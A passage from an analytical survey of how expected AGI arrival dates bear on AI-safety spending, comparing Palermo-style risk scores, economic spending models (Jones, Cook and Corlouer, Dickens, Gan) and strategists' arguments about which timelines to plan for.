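| Ord's estimate of existential risk, with AI | 1 in 600 | 3 | +0.5 |

The choice of background changes the score by about three units. Even people who agree to include man-made risks and leave out AI would struggle to agree on a number. Engineered pandemics make up half of Ord's remaining 1 in 15, with a 1 in 30 chance of existential catastrophe. Other researchers have called the chance of extinction from an engineered pathogen extremely low. If the pandemic risk were negligible, the background would fall to 1 in 3,000 a year and R would double to 15.

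Including AI in the background risk makes the score circular, because AI is then compared partly with itself. On Ord's figures, AI accounts for 60% of existential risk over the century, so R for the century is 0.6. If the chance of an AI catastrophe were five times as high, at 50%, the total risk would rise to about 57% and R to only 0.88. The score would rise by less than 0.2 units, instead of the 0.7 that a fivefold increase should produce. R for the century could never exceed 1.

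If the background risk included AI, an AI score would mostly compare the risk from AI with itself. Asteroid scores avoid this problem because a single asteroid contributes almost nothing to the background. Chesley and colleagues note that R for the entire population of asteroids and comets should, in theory, add up to exactly 1.

Man-made background risks also change. Chesley and colleagues refused to use the threat from undiscovered asteroids alone as their background, because it shrinks as surveys find more of them. Any background that includes nuclear war has the same problem. If governments dismantled their nuclear weapons, the background would fall and AI's score would rise, even if AI were no more dangerous than before.

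Finally, the background depends on the severity of the catastrophe. Turchin and Denkenberger estimated a 10% chance that a natural pandemic would kill a tenth of humanity this century, or about 1 in 1,000 a year. An AI catastrophe that killed the same number of people, again with a 5% chance in ten years, would score at most +0.7. Permanent loss of control to AI is harder to score, because it could happen without extinction and the fossil record contains nothing like it.

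### Scoring an arrival distribution

Adding up R over all the possible dates, as astronomers do for asteroids, gives this formula for AGI:

R = Σ p(t) × q(t) / (fB × t)

If q(t) is the same at every date, this simplifies to

R = (q / fB) × Σ p(t)/t

The dates affect the score only through the sum of p(t)/t. In the three-date example, the sum is 0.20/2 + 0.40/10 + 0.40/30 = 0.153. Replacing the distribution with its median or mean would give a lower figure.

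| Date used | Σ p(t)/t | R, with a natural background of 1 in 87,000 | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| All three dates | 0.153 | 667 | +2.8 |
| Median, 10 years | 0.100 | 435 | +2.6 |
| Mean, 16.4 years | 0.061 | 265 | +2.4 |

The sum is never lower than the figure for the mean date, because bringing a date forward raises 1/t by more than an equal delay lowers it. In this example, the three dates together score the same as an AGI certain to arrive in about 6.5 years. The rows differ little compared with the three units that depend on the background, but the two-year case contributes 65% of R with only 20% of the probability. If early AGI were also more dangerous, with q(t) at 10%, 5% and 2% for the three dates, the two-year case would contribute 82%.

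A more serious flaw is that the sum grows without limit as possible dates approach the present, so a planner could greatly increase it by moving a single percentage point of probability from the thirty-year case to a much earlier date.

| New date for 1% of the probability | Σ p(t)/t | Score |
|---|---|---|
| 1 year | 0.163 | +2.9 |
| 1 month | 0.27 | +3.1 |
| 1 day | 3.8 | +4.2 |
| 1 hour | 88 | +5.6 |

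With the date an hour away, that 1% accounts for more than 99% of the score. The total chance of catastrophe is still 5%.

Nobody would give AGI a 1% chance of arriving in the next hour, but smooth distributions have a milder version of the same problem. Suppose AGI is equally likely to arrive at any moment in the next 20 years. The sum is 0.15 if the planner leaves out the first year, 0.44 if they leave out only the first day, and 1.01 if they leave out only the first second. Each tenfold cut in the omitted period adds about 0.12, so the sum grows without limit as that period shrinks.

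This rarely matters for asteroids, because astronomers can remove a possible impact date from the list once it passes without an impact. But until AGI arrives, there may always be some chance that it will arrive in the next few days.

A planner could count every date within the next year as one year away, but would have to defend the choice of a year. Using the mean date avoids this problem but gives remote dates too much influence. If the thirty-year case became a 300-year case, the mean would rise to 124 years and R at the mean date would fall by 87%, even though the chances of AGI in 2 and 10 years had not changed. The sum of p(t)/t would fall by only 8%.

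### Comparisons, warnings and budgets

A score could still be useful for comparing threats. Two threats of the same severity have the same background fB, so the difference between their scores depends only on P/ΔT. A 5% chance of extinction from AI in ten years scores 0.7 higher than a 1% chance of extinction from an engineered pandemic in ten years, whether the background is 1 in 87,000 or 1 in 600. The probabilities would have to come from the same panel, since disagreement between forecasters could easily shift the scores by more than 0.7.

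Changes in the score over time can also be measured without an agreed background. If a panel's date for AGI moved from 20 years away to 10 and its estimate of the danger stayed the same, the score would rise by 0.3 against any fixed background. A funder could agree in advance to review its plans whenever the score rose by, say, half a unit, meaning P/ΔT had roughly tripled. The −2 threshold for cross-checks between asteroid monitors worked in a similar way. The funder would have to fix the minimum date as well as the background, or small changes in the chance of AGI next week could trigger a review.

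For the public, a phrase like "435 times as likely as natural extinction over the same decade" is clearer than "+2.6", and it specifies the background risk. Turchin and Denkenberger also mention a chart with separate axes for probability, severity and timing, which would show readers whether a threat had moved because it became more likely or because it came closer in time.

A funder cannot use the score to decide how much to spend, because it leaves out m(t), the amount by which a unit of work lowers the risk. In the three-date example, the two-year case makes up 65% of the score even when the work, such as training researchers, takes five years to help. A funder who divided a training budget according to the score would spend most of it on the two-year case, which would come too soon for the training to help.

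The score would also not reflect a breakthrough in alignment methods by itself. If a new technique made each year of research ten times as effective, the case for funding that research could change immediately, but R would stay the same until forecasters expected the work to make AGI safer, and then it would fall.

A falling score could be a poor reason to cut spending. Turchin and Denkenberger point out that anyone who gives a probability of catastrophe should say whether it assumes any attempt at prevention, and the estimates in their chart assume none. Forecasters of AI catastrophe often don't specify this. If an estimate is low because it assumes people will keep funding alignment work, a funder who stopped because of it would make it wrong. Models used to set budgets have to include the effect of the spending itself.

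## Models of how much to spend and when

Economists and AI safety researchers have built models in which spending on prevention lowers the probability of catastrophe. *How Much Should We Spend to Reduce A.I.’s Existential Risk?* (Jones 2025) estimates what share of its income the United States should spend if AI becomes dangerous at a known date. Tristan Cook and Guillaume Corlouer built a model for the Center on Long-Term Risk in 2022 to work out how fast a charitable funder should spend when nobody knows the date.

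### A danger with a known date

Jones, an economist at Stanford, begins with the Covid-19 pandemic, in which the United States gave up nearly 4% of GDP to limit a disease with a mortality rate of about 0.3%. Many experts think the risk from AI is at least that large. US agencies value a life at about $10 million when they write safety rules, so avoiding a 1% chance of death is worth $100,000 a person, more than a year's GDP per person (about $86,000).

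*The Economics of p(doom)* put a price on removing the risk completely. Jones also allows for the limited effect of spending. In his model, people set aside part of their income for T years. At the end of that time AI either kills everyone or doesn't, and the danger is over. With spending restated in years of GDP, his formula for the risk is

risk = δ₀ × [1 − φ + φ × (1 − ξ)^n]

Here δ₀ is the risk if nobody spends anything, φ is the share of that risk that spending can remove, and n is total spending in years of GDP. ξ is the fraction of the removable part that one year's GDP would eliminate. Jones's baseline is a 1% risk in ten years' time, with φ and ξ both at one half. Spending one year's GDP would then cut the risk to 0.75%, spending two years' GDP would cut it to 0.625%, and no amount would bring it below 0.5%.

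People should keep spending until the last dollar does only as much good as it would if they consumed it. Jones writes this first-order condition as

u′(c) = −δ′(x) × β × V

The left side is the benefit of a little more consumption now. On the right, −δ′(x) is the fall in risk from a little more spending, V is the value of the life that survivors go on to enjoy, and β discounts that life by 1% for each year of waiting. Rearranging gives the share of GDP to spend, s:

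s / (1 − s) = η × δ × v

Here η is the percentage by which the risk falls when spending rises by 1%, δ is the risk that remains, and v is the value of a person's remaining life in years of consumption. Jones first tries deliberately low values (η = 0.01, δ = 1% and v = 180 years), which give about 1.8% of GDP. The best share in the full model's baseline is much higher, at 15.8% of GDP every year for ten years, enough to eliminate two thirds of the removable risk.

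| Change from the baseline | Best share of GDP per year |
|---|---|
| None | 15.8% |
| Risk without spending is 0.5% | 8.3% |
| Risk without spending is 2% | 23.2% |
| Money can remove only 20% of the risk | 5.9% |
| A year's GDP eliminates 20% of the removable risk | 7.2% |
| A year's GDP eliminates 80% of the removable risk | 12.5% |
| A life is worth $5 million | 8.3% |
| Future people count, in numbers equal to today's population | 29.5% |

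The best share to spend can shrink as spending becomes more effective. It rises from 7.2% to 15.8% as ξ goes from 20% to 50%, but falls to 12.5% at 80%, because a smaller sum then achieves most of the possible reduction in risk.

Jones also ran 10 million simulations with inputs drawn at random, including a risk between 0% and 2% and a date between 5 and 20 years away. On average, the best share of GDP to spend on reducing the risk was 8.1%. In about a third of the runs it was zero, because the risk was tiny or spending could do little to reduce it. When he let the risk go as high as 10%, the average rose to 20.7%, and the best share was zero in 13% of runs.

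The 8.1% is an average of answers for people who each know their own inputs, which is a different problem from the one facing a planner who doesn't know them. The expected benefit of spending is proportional to the risk, δ₀, so a planner unsure only whether the risk is 0% or 2% should act as if it were 1%, which in Jones's model means spending 15.8%. The zeros also don't mean that such a planner has a one in three chance of being right to spend nothing.

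When the paper appeared as a book chapter later in 2025, Jones kept his main conclusion that spending at least 1% of GDP a year is justified in most of the cases he considered. Gilson (2026) reports that this comes to more than $310 billion a year and that Jones was still quoting the average of slightly more than 8%.

### What changes when the date is later

In Jones's model, optimal yearly spending falls from 16.9% to 10.2% of GDP if the danger is 20 years away instead of 5. Total spending still rises, from about 0.85 to 2.0 times annual GDP, because the spending lasts longer. R on the Palermo scale would fall to a quarter of its value with the same delay.

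However, the baseline answer adds up to 1.58 years of GDP, which is more than the resulting cut in risk would be worth. Jones notes in slides from August 2025 that spending a year's GDP would cut the baseline risk from 1% to 0.75%. At $10 million a life, that cut is worth $25,000 a person, but a year's GDP is about $86,000 a person. The benefit is less than a third of the cost, and spending a second year's GDP would bring even less benefit.

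The mismatch arises because Jones treats the T years as a single period. He counts the protection from all T years of spending but only one year of lost consumption. Solving his equation this way reproduces his answers for 5, 10 and 20 years. If every year's lost consumption is counted, the best amount to spend is zero at all three dates. For a danger ten years away, spending is then worthwhile only if the risk exceeds about 2.4%.

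Heavy spending still makes sense at higher estimates of the risk. The last two columns below include every year's cost and use a 5% risk, the AI researchers' median estimate for outcomes as bad as extinction.

| Years until the danger | Jones's yearly share, 1% risk | Total, in years of GDP | Yearly share with every year's cost, 5% risk | Total, in years of GDP |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 16.9% | 0.85 | 16.9% | 0.85 |
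| 10 | 15.8% | 1.58 | 8.3% | 0.83 |
| 20 | 10.2% | 2.04 | 1.5% | 0.31 |

(The first row is the same in both versions because a fivefold risk exactly offsets a fivefold cost.)

With the full cost included, total spending falls as the date moves away, mainly because Jones's baseline counts only people alive today. He assumes that the average person has 40 years left, so a catastrophe in 5 years would take away 35 of those years, and one in 20 years would take away 20. If the loss were equally bad at every date, yearly spending for a catastrophe in 20 years would be about 6% of GDP, and total spending would rise to 1.2 years of GDP. Whether a later danger deserves more or less total effort depends largely on whether we count future people.

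### Cost-benefit tests for governments

A government can also use the value of a life to test whether a particular set of measures is worth its cost, without working out the best total to spend. Shulman and Thornley do this in *How Much Should Governments Pay to Prevent Catastrophes?* for a ten-year American programme against nuclear war, pandemics and AI disasters. They count only catastrophes that kill at least 5 billion people, and estimate that the programme would cost less than $400 billion and lower the chance of such a catastrophe by at least 0.1 percentage points.

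That reduction would save 181,500 American lives on average. At $7 million each, the lowest figure the US Department of Transportation uses, those lives are worth $1.27 trillion. Shulman and Thornley assume the government pays the full cost at the start and gets the benefit only after ten years. Discounting the benefit at 7% a year, the highest rate in official guidance, leaves $646 billion, which still exceeds the cost. With estimates they consider more reasonable, the benefits are over 20 times the cost.

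At most $10 billion of the programme is for AI safety and governance, and most of the rest is for preventing pandemics. On the same cautious assumptions, the AI portion would pay for itself if it lowered the chance of catastrophe by about 1 in 65,000. This test is much easier to pass than Jones's because it concerns the first few billion dollars, which may do far more good per dollar than the hundredth billion. But passing it still depends on a judgment about what the money would achieve, and Shulman and Thornley defend their 0.1 points as a low bar without measuring it.

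The discount rate determines how much delay matters. At 7%, the whole programme would fail the test if its benefits came more than 17 years after the money was spent. At 3%, it would still pass with a delay of 20 years.

In *Existential AI risk*, a published comment on Jones, Chevalier (2025) looks at what governments have paid to prevent asteroid impacts. She estimates that an asteroid has a 2.4 in a million chance each year of destroying the United States or a large part of it, and guesses that American planetary defence has halved this. Over ten years, that would save about 4,000 lives on average for $3 billion (a generous estimate of the cost), or roughly $0.75 million a life. Jones's corresponding figure is $7.5 million.

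Americans seem to want protection from asteroids, since 60% in a 2023 Pew survey wanted it to be a top priority for NASA. Chevalier suggests that voters may struggle to judge very small probabilities, and that countries can rely on each other's spending because deflecting an asteroid protects all of them. She expects both problems to be worse with AI, where the probability is a matter of opinion and a country that holds back may lose money to one that doesn't.

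*The Paradox of Doom* (2025) gives another reason for low spending. People who think humanity may soon go extinct have less reason to invest in anything long-term, including preventing extinction, so a greater danger can weaken the incentive to reduce it. This doesn't happen in Jones's model, because those who survive the one-time danger face no further risk from AI.

In *Discussion of “How Much Should We Spend to Reduce AI’s Existential Risk?”*, Lashkari questions whether a planner can choose safety spending separately from the pace of AI development, since most proposals for reducing the risk would also affect development. He also points out that Jones's planner decides once, whereas real governments would learn about the danger over time. For comparison, he puts American spending on climate change at 0.6–1.2% of GDP, about the level Jones gives as a minimum for AI.

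### A funder who does not know the date

Cook and Corlouer replace Jones's fixed date with an arrival distribution. They imagine one funder who controls all the charitable money set aside for AI risk, and who wants only to raise the chance that AGI goes well. The funder has a stock of money, a stock of safety research and a stock of influence over AI developers. Each year the funder spends some money on research and some on influence, and invests the rest. With their best guesses for the main inputs, the stocks change as follows:

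yearly change in money = investment returns − spending

yearly change in research = (research spending)^0.3 − 3% of existing research

yearly change in influence = (influence spending)^0.2 × (existing influence)^0.3 × competition factor − 25% of existing influence

The powers of 0.3 and 0.2 on spending represent diminishing returns. Doubling a year's research budget produces only 23% more research, so a funder who spreads a sum evenly over ten years gets five times as much research as one who spends it all in one year. Influence fades quickly, and competition makes it more expensive. By 2022, a dollar bought about 60% as much influence as it had in 2015, and Cook and Corlouer expected this figure to fall eventually to 2%.

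Research and influence together make up "preparedness", S. If AGI arrives in year t, the chance that it goes well is an S-shaped function of preparedness at that time:

success(t) = 1 / (1 + e^(−l × (S − S₀)))

The curve is flat when preparedness is very low, steep around S₀, where success has a 50% chance, and flat again near certainty. The constant l sets how steep it is. The funder chooses the spending schedule that maximises

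Σ p(t) × success(t) × e^(−0.02t)

The last factor applies a 2% annual discount, mainly for other catastrophes that might make the work useless. In the notation of the three-date example, success(t) is 1 − q(t), so spending now changes the danger at every later date by an amount that depends on the date.

Cook and Corlouer solved the model for three median dates and three levels of difficulty. The table gives the average share of its money that the funder should spend each year between 2022 and 2030. The last row gives ranges because their text has slightly different figures.

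| Difficulty | Chance of success if AGI had arrived in 2022 | Median date 2030 | Median date 2040 | Median date 2050 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Easy | 25% | 25% | 18% | 15% |
| Medium | 10% | 30% | 12% | 10% |
| Hard | 4% | 35% | 6–8% | 5–9% |

An earlier median date always means faster spending. A hard problem calls for faster spending than an easy one if the median is 2030, but slower spending if it is 2040 or 2050.

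The shape of the success curve probably explains this reversal. On the easy curve, the funder needs 5.5 more units of preparedness to reach a 50% chance of success, and the next unit adds 3.8 percentage points. On the hard curve, the funder needs 64 more units, and the next one adds only 0.2 points. A funder with an easy problem soon reaches the point where further units add less, and can save the rest of the money in case AGI comes late. With a hard problem, each unit adds more than the one before, so the funder does best to have as much preparedness as possible when AGI is likely to arrive. That means spending now if the likely date is 2030, but the funder can let the money grow first if it is 2050.

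The choice of schedule matters most when AGI is near. Compared with spending a constant 4% a year, the best schedule raises the funder's discounted chance of success by 39% in the medium case with a 2030 median, but by less than 2% in the hard case with a 2050 median. (These are proportional gains, so a 39% gain would turn a 20% chance into about 28%.)

In November 2022 Cook added simulations that allowed for uncertainty about nearly all the inputs, though they used few samples. The best constant spending rate was 4–6% a year. If the rate could change in 2030, the best plan was to spend about 8% a year before then and 6% after. Even these rates were above actual spending at the time, which Cook and Corlouer put at 3% at most.

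All of these figures are for 2022. The starting budget of $4 billion was a rough share of donors' wealth, which Cook put at $32.3 billion in October 2022. More than half of that belonged to Sam Bankman-Fried, whose company FTX went bankrupt the following month. The earliest median date for AGI was 2030, and the arrival distribution started from zero, which left little chance of AGI in the first few years. Cook and Corlouer acknowledged that giving more weight to those years would raise initial spending, at least in a second version of their model that separates building capacity from using it.

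### Why Dickens's model spends more slowly

*How do AI timelines affect the urgency of working on AI safety?* by Michael Dickens presents a simpler model, in which a group of donors decides once a decade how much of its capital to spend on safety research and invests the rest. Nobody knows how much research is enough. If the donors haven't funded enough by the time AGI arrives, everyone dies. If they have, humanity survives and they can spend the remaining money on other good things.

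If the median date for AGI is 2050, the best spending rate peaks at about 3% a year. If the median is ten years away, the best rate is 5% a year for the first decade, then 1–2% if AGI still hasn't appeared. If it is a century away, the donors should spend nothing for 50 years and then about 1% a year.

Much of the difference from Cook and Corlouer comes from how Dickens values leftover money. He sets its value to the logarithm of the amount, so every dollar spent on safety has a cost even if AGI goes well. In an earlier draft he gave it no value, and spending in the model was then far higher each decade, sometimes using all the remaining money at once. Cook and Corlouer also give leftover money no value. They acknowledge this limitation and suggest using their schedule only for money that a funder has already set aside for AI.

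Dickens also assumes that donors can turn any amount of money into research immediately, so they lose nothing by saving for decades and then spending heavily. Cook and Corlouer's funder would waste most of the money by spending it that quickly. Dickens's donors also don't buy influence, so they have no reason to spend early before its price rises.

Which model is more realistic depends on who is spending. Dickens assumes that funding AI safety means giving up something else, which is true of a foundation that also pays for malaria nets but not of a fund that exists only to reduce AI risk. For both, the assumption that money becomes research instantly is hard to defend, since training a researcher takes years.

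### How far to trust the schedules

The estimates of returns to spending are guesses. Cook wrote that he had spent at least five minutes thinking about each input, "sometimes no more". His 90% interval for the exponent on research spending ran from 0.1 to 0.6, so doubling a year's budget could produce anywhere from 7% to 52% more research. Higher returns call for faster spending. Cook and Corlouer respond to this uncertainty by publishing their code and urging readers to enter their own numbers.

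Gan (2026), in *Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines*, notes that nobody has measured how much a month of safety research lowers the risk of catastrophe. He models a leading AI company during the 18 months between AI that fully automates software engineering and AI that outperforms top experts at virtually everything. To keep the monthly risk under a ceiling of about 1%, the company's safety research would have to cut the danger from its final system by a factor of about 57. If research is as productive as Gan's central figure, which comes from the judgments of the AI Futures Project, this would take at least 17 months with all the company's computing power devoted to it. If research is less than 57% as productive, the company can't do it within the 30 months allowed.

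Cook and Corlouer consider the omission of outside research their model's biggest weakness, especially for late dates. Academics and AI companies also do safety work, and some of it might make the funder's own work unnecessary. They reply that the omission doesn't matter if outsiders do little, and that the funder's schedule doesn't matter if outsiders do a lot. This doesn't cover the case where outsiders do a moderate amount and do more each year. Cotton-Barratt's crowding argument implies that the funder's money is then worth most before the others arrive, so the best schedule would probably be faster than the one in the table.

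Other people's donations create a similar problem. *Contra MacAskill on saving money* argues against saving because employees and investors at AI companies hold large fortunes that they have promised to give away but can't yet sell. Suppose that a donor's influence is proportional to their share of all donations. A donor who gives $1 billion this year might supply half the total. If the donor waits until the money has grown to $10 billion, other people's AI shares will have grown too, and the $10 billion might be 1% of a trillion dollars a year. The philosopher William MacAskill argues for waiting because donors will later be able to pay for AI systems to do the work that people do now. *We need unhobbled donors* argues against waiting because some opportunities in 2026, such as influencing elections, will be gone by 2028. It is an appeal for donations and doesn't estimate returns. Still,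 a model that treats money as equally useful in every year would miss these effects.

The model also assumes that spending does not affect when AGI arrives. A funder might use influence to win laws that slow development, which would leave more time for research. Cook and Corlouer think funders probably have too little power over early arrival dates for this to change the results much, but are less sure about later dates.

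Gan's two models suggest that the effect of delay could be small or large, depending on how much delay society allows. In *Safety Research and the Allocation of Frontier Compute*, a company that moves computing power from its customers to safety research, mostly early on, cuts the chance of catastrophe from 75% to 51% without delaying any new AI system. The best rule he tested that also slows development lowers the chance by less than one additional percentage point. In *Risk Ceilings*, the company may delay by up to a year. It first puts all its computing power into safety research, then follows its original development path while using the growth in computing power to continue the safety research. The chance of catastrophe falls from 75% to 8%, and customers lose 13% of the value of five years' service. The 75% is an assumption in both models, and the benefit of a delay depends on the company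 using the time for safety research.

Cook and Corlouer's treatment of a late warning has a technical flaw, because its results depend on the unit used for money. They allow for a "fire alarm", a point at which the funder learns that AGI is, say, six months away and can spend some of the remaining money at once. In their results, the ability to spend 10% of the money in those six months raises the chance of success by 36%. They expected last-minute money to buy less research, so they lowered the power on spending from 0.3 to 0.05. But lowering the power reduces the result only for numbers above 1. If $400 million is entered as 400, in millions, it buys less research after the alarm than before it, but if it is entered as 0.4, in billions, it buys more. They used millions, which gives the direction they intended, but a different unit would change the size of the effect. The schedules in the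 table are unaffected because they assume no alarm.

### Moving the danger from 5 years away to 20

All these methods give a distant danger less attention each year than a near one, but the size of the difference varies widely. For Jones's model and the cost-benefit test, the table compares a danger with a fixed date 5 years away with one 20 years away. Cook and Corlouer's figures compare median dates 8 and 28 years away.

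| Method | What changes | Effect of the later date |
|---|---|---|
| Palermo formula | R | Falls to a quarter |
| Jones, as published | Yearly share of GDP | Falls by 40% |
| Jones, as published | Total spending | Rises 2.4 times |
| Jones, with every year's cost and a 5% risk | Yearly share of GDP | Falls by 91% |
| Jones, with every year's cost and a 5% risk | Total spending | Falls by 64% |
| Shulman and Thornley, 7% discount rate | Value of the same cut in risk | Falls by 64% |
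| Shulman and Thornley, 3% discount rate | Value of the same cut in risk | Falls by 36% |
| Cook and Corlouer, easy problem | Yearly share of the funder's money | Falls by 40% |
| Cook and Corlouer, hard problem | Yearly share of the funder's money | Falls by 74–86% |

When the lead time quadruples, the Palermo R falls to a quarter, regardless of the danger or what anyone can do about it. In the spending models, the reduction depends on how hard the problem is, how quickly extra spending loses its effect and whose lives count, so no single power of the lead time could account for all of these.

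A longer lead time can also change what the money should buy. Replying to a reader, Dickens adapted his model to people's working time instead of money. He assumed that the field had 1% of the labour it would need, that recruiting and training made it grow by 20% a year, and that the median date for AGI was 2050. In the model, the best plan was to put all the labour into recruiting and training until 2050, then spend about 30% of each decade's labour on research. The field would be fully occupied until 2050, but it would produce no safety research if AGI came before then.

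## Arguments about which arrival dates to plan for

Every spending model needs a figure for leverage, and most of those figures are guesses. AI safety strategists argue about leverage directly, usually in short essays and the comments below them. Their arguments rest on informed judgement rather than measurement, as several of them admit.

### What to do early and what to leave until later

Ord (2014), in *The timing of labour aimed at reducing existential risk*, considered when an hour of work does the most good against a threat decades away. His argument for waiting is that people are nearsighted about the future. Someone who spends ten years on making self-improving AI safer might later learn that a different part of AI was more dangerous, that regulation would have helped more, or that mainstream researchers would have done the same work anyway. Ten years of work closer to the threat's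 arrival would be more likely to address the right problem.

Other effects favour an early start. The sooner a field corrects its course, the less effort it wastes. People who acquire skills or influence early can use them for longer. Recruiting compounds, because new recruits can bring in others. Some research also has stages that must be completed in order, so extra people at the end can't make up for missing years. Ord was least sure of this last effect, since examples from business suggested that a head start of a couple of years might be enough.

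Ord concluded that the field should spend the next decade mainly on choosing its direction, building skills and growing, and leave most research on specific risks for later. He thought it plausible that specific research in 2014 had less than a tenth of the value it would have later, and that work on growth had ten times as much. A reader objected that a movement needs real research to gather around, because people who only talk about doing research attract others who like to talk about it. Ord had partly allowed for this by accepting that some early research might be needed to test whether the risk was credible and to win academic respect.

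This advice assumed a long wait. In 2014, Ord expected most of the risk to lie 25 to 35 years away, because a survey of 174 experts had given a median date of 2040 for roughly human-level AI, or 2050 among the most prominent AI researchers. His own median is now 2038, so the date has hardly changed since 2014, but it is now only about 12 years away.

A shorter wait weakens the case for spending effort on growing the field. A field that grows by 20% a year becomes about 95 times as large in 25 years, close to the hundredfold return that Ord thought an early hour of movement-building could bring. It becomes only about nine times as large in 12 years, and grows by only 44% in two. By Ord's reasoning, direct research should take a larger share of the effort now than it did in 2014.

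### The case for early dates

Ryan Greenblatt agrees that nobody can predict the date precisely, but argues that most people should still focus on early dates. In a comment on Ord's 2026 essay for Forethought, he put the chance that AI will fully automate AI research at about 25% within two and a half years and 50% within five.

Greenblatt favors planning for early dates partly because many more people will probably work on the problem if AGI comes late. He also thinks an early arrival is easier to prepare for, because less will have changed by then, and planners can guess which companies would build the system, by what methods and under which political leaders. This reverses Ord's nearsightedness argument, because planners see the near future best. Greenblatt also expects early AGI to be more dangerous, so there is more risk to reduce. Finally, he thinks work aimed at early dates usually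 stays useful if AGI comes later, while work aimed at late dates is less useful if AGI comes early.

Delaney adds in *What timelines to act on* that switching from planning for early dates to planning for later ones is easier than the reverse, because a late arrival leaves time to change plans. In the three-date example, suppose researchers do the same amount of work every year and spend the first two years entirely on the two-year case. If AGI doesn't arrive then, they still have eight years to prepare for the ten-year date. If it doesn't arrive then either, they have another 20 years.

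Some work must start early, however. If founding a research field takes nine years, a planner who first waits two years to see whether AGI arrives will finish too late if it arrives in ten. For this reason, Delaney makes an exception for community building.

Higher risk doesn't always mean higher leverage, either. On the S-shaped success curve in Cook and Corlouer's spending model, a little more preparedness does only 36% as much good when the chance of success is 90% as when it is 50%, and only 19% as much when the chance is 5%. Early AGI would therefore offer more leverage than late AGI if it were moderately dangerous, but possibly less if there were almost no chance of success. Delaney argues that someone who thinks catastrophe unlikely should concentrate on early dates, where most of the danger probably lies, while someone who thinks it very likely might do better to prepare for late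 dates, when humanity would have a better chance of surviving.

Early AGI might be safer in one respect. William MacAskill and Mia Taylor, in a January 2026 note for Forethought, point out that today's models learn from human writing, which may make it easier to train them to act on human values. A system that had learned from scratch to win strategy games might be much harder to align. AGI in 2027 would probably come from today's methods, while later AGI might not. MacAskill and Taylor still think the overall risk is probably higher for early dates, mainly because AI would improve faster and people would have less time to react.

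Planning for early dates can also do harm if AGI comes late. One reader told Greenblatt that AI companies use the prospect of imminent AGI to justify racing to the front. Another replied that the companies would race anyway. In his essay for Forethought, Ord warns that if many years pass without the changes that safety advocates predicted, people may dismiss their ideas just when they need to be heard.

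### Treating the 10% date as the deadline

Colbourn (2022), in *AGI x-risk timelines*, proposed that forecasters lead with the year by which AGI has a 10% chance of arriving, and that researchers treat that year as their deadline for solving alignment. He thought that relying on the median year put too many lives at risk. He argued, using an analogy from the computer scientist Stuart Russell, that humanity would be doing much more if there were a 10% chance of aliens landing in the next 10 to 15 years.

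The date to plan for depends heavily on the percentage chosen. Ord's 10% date is around 2029, nine years before his median. In the three-date example, the 10% date is the two-year case, even though AGI has an 80% chance of arriving later.

Readers mostly disputed Colbourn's evidence. He had claimed a growing consensus that AGI had at least a 10% chance of arriving within ten years. Stefan Schubert replied that Colbourn's main source put the chance above 10% within 14 years, not ten, and that one person's estimate wasn't a consensus. Another reader cited a 2019 survey that put the chance at about 8% by 2032. Colbourn had also written that most alignment researchers put the chance of catastrophe, given AGI, above 50%. Rohin Shah told him this was wrong, and Colbourn replaced it with a survey median of 30%.

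The dispute over dates matters less now that Ord, whose median is later than many people's, gives a 20% chance within five years. But the rule has a deeper flaw, which is that the deadline is set without considering what people can achieve before it. A planner who followed the rule strictly in the three-date example would cancel every five-year project, even those that would help greatly in 80% of cases. Space agencies avoid this problem with asteroids by setting different thresholds for different responses.

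Peter Wildeford asked what people should do differently if they accepted the argument. Colbourn suggested putting 100 to 1,000 times more resources into the problem. The date alone can't justify that increase, because the right amount also depends on how much the extra resources would achieve.

He also proposed a survey asking each forecaster for the year of their 10% date and the probability of catastrophe if AGI arrived that year. A more general version would ask about every year to estimate q(t).

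### What survival would be worth at each date

MacAskill and Taylor think the usual argument about leverage leaves out a factor. Work that prevents an AI takeover does more good if the world that survives is a good one. They therefore write its value as

value of preventing takeover = cut in takeover risk × value of the future without a takeover

They compare three scenarios, in which AI fully automates AI research by the end of 2027, 2035 or 2045. In the 2027 scenario, a leading American company achieves this in a world much like today's, with no binding international agreements and little time to use AI for safety research. By 2035, governments would have had a decade of experience with AI, but China would have a substantial chance of leading. By 2045, China and the United States would be about equally likely to lead, and AI would probably improve more slowly once it had taken over AI research.

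MacAskill and Taylor each estimated the chance that a world without an AI takeover would avoid several other ways of going wrong. Each row in the table assumes success in the rows above it.

| Estimate (Taylor / MacAskill) | 2027 | 2035 | 2045 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fewer than 20 people don't end up controlling almost everything | 76% / 80.1% | 80% / 86.5% | 75% / 80.1% |
| No other catastrophe, such as a pandemic or great-power war | 97% / 98.5% | 96% / 97% | 95% / 95.5% |
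| Enough people with good values have power | 57% / 16% | 65% / 19.5% | 55% / 13.7% |
| Those people's values don't go astray, and they can bargain with others | 50% / 34.5% | 55% / 41.6% | 40% / 40.1% |
| Product | 0.21 / 0.044 | 0.27 / 0.068 | 0.16 / 0.042 |

MacAskill and Taylor estimate that the future is worth about 30–50% more if AI automates its own research in 2035 than if it does so in 2027. Early arrival lowers the value mainly because a small group might seize power during very rapid progress, and late arrival does so mainly because authoritarian governments might have more influence. Their estimates of the future's value differ by a factor of roughly four to five, largely because MacAskill sets a much higher bar for good values, but only the ratios between the values for different dates affect which dates to plan for.

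They also report that the future is worth 55–90% more with a 2035 date than with a 2045 date. The upper figure appears to be an error. Taylor's published value for 2045 is 0.14, but her four estimates multiply to 0.16. Using 0.16 reduces the advantage of 2035 from 93% to 75% without changing the order of the dates.

On these figures, and leaving aside which scenario is more likely, someone should plan for the 2027 scenario rather than the 2035 one if they could cut takeover risk by 30–50% more in the 2027 scenario. MacAskill and Taylor think this may well be true of experienced researchers and policymakers who can start immediately. They advise funders to focus closer to 2035, because organisations would struggle to spend tens of billions of dollars effectively before 2027. By 2035, funders could train more people and support new organisations, and perhaps pay for large numbers of AI workers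 to do safety research.

They give different advice again for work on other problems, such as preventing coups or improving public debate. This work is useful only if humanity avoids an AI takeover, which they think is more likely if AI arrives late, so they tentatively recommend planning for dates like 2045.

MacAskill and Taylor call many of their numbers "illegible guesses" and write that a slightly different model, or the same exercise on another day, could have put 2027 first. They had expected the value of the future to rise steadily with later dates, but changed their minds while making the estimates. They consider the formula more important than the results. Their advice to researchers is also less current now, because the 2027 scenario was almost two years away when they published it and is now about one year away.

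### How much leverage it takes to change a plan

*Timelines to what?*, an essay on the Substack of the grantmaker Coefficient Giving, is mainly about when people will make the most important decisions about AI, some of which may come before AGI and others after it. One reader of Ord's essay was similarly concerned that the ability to take over the world might arrive years before or after mass unemployment, so no single milestone would give everybody the right date to plan for.

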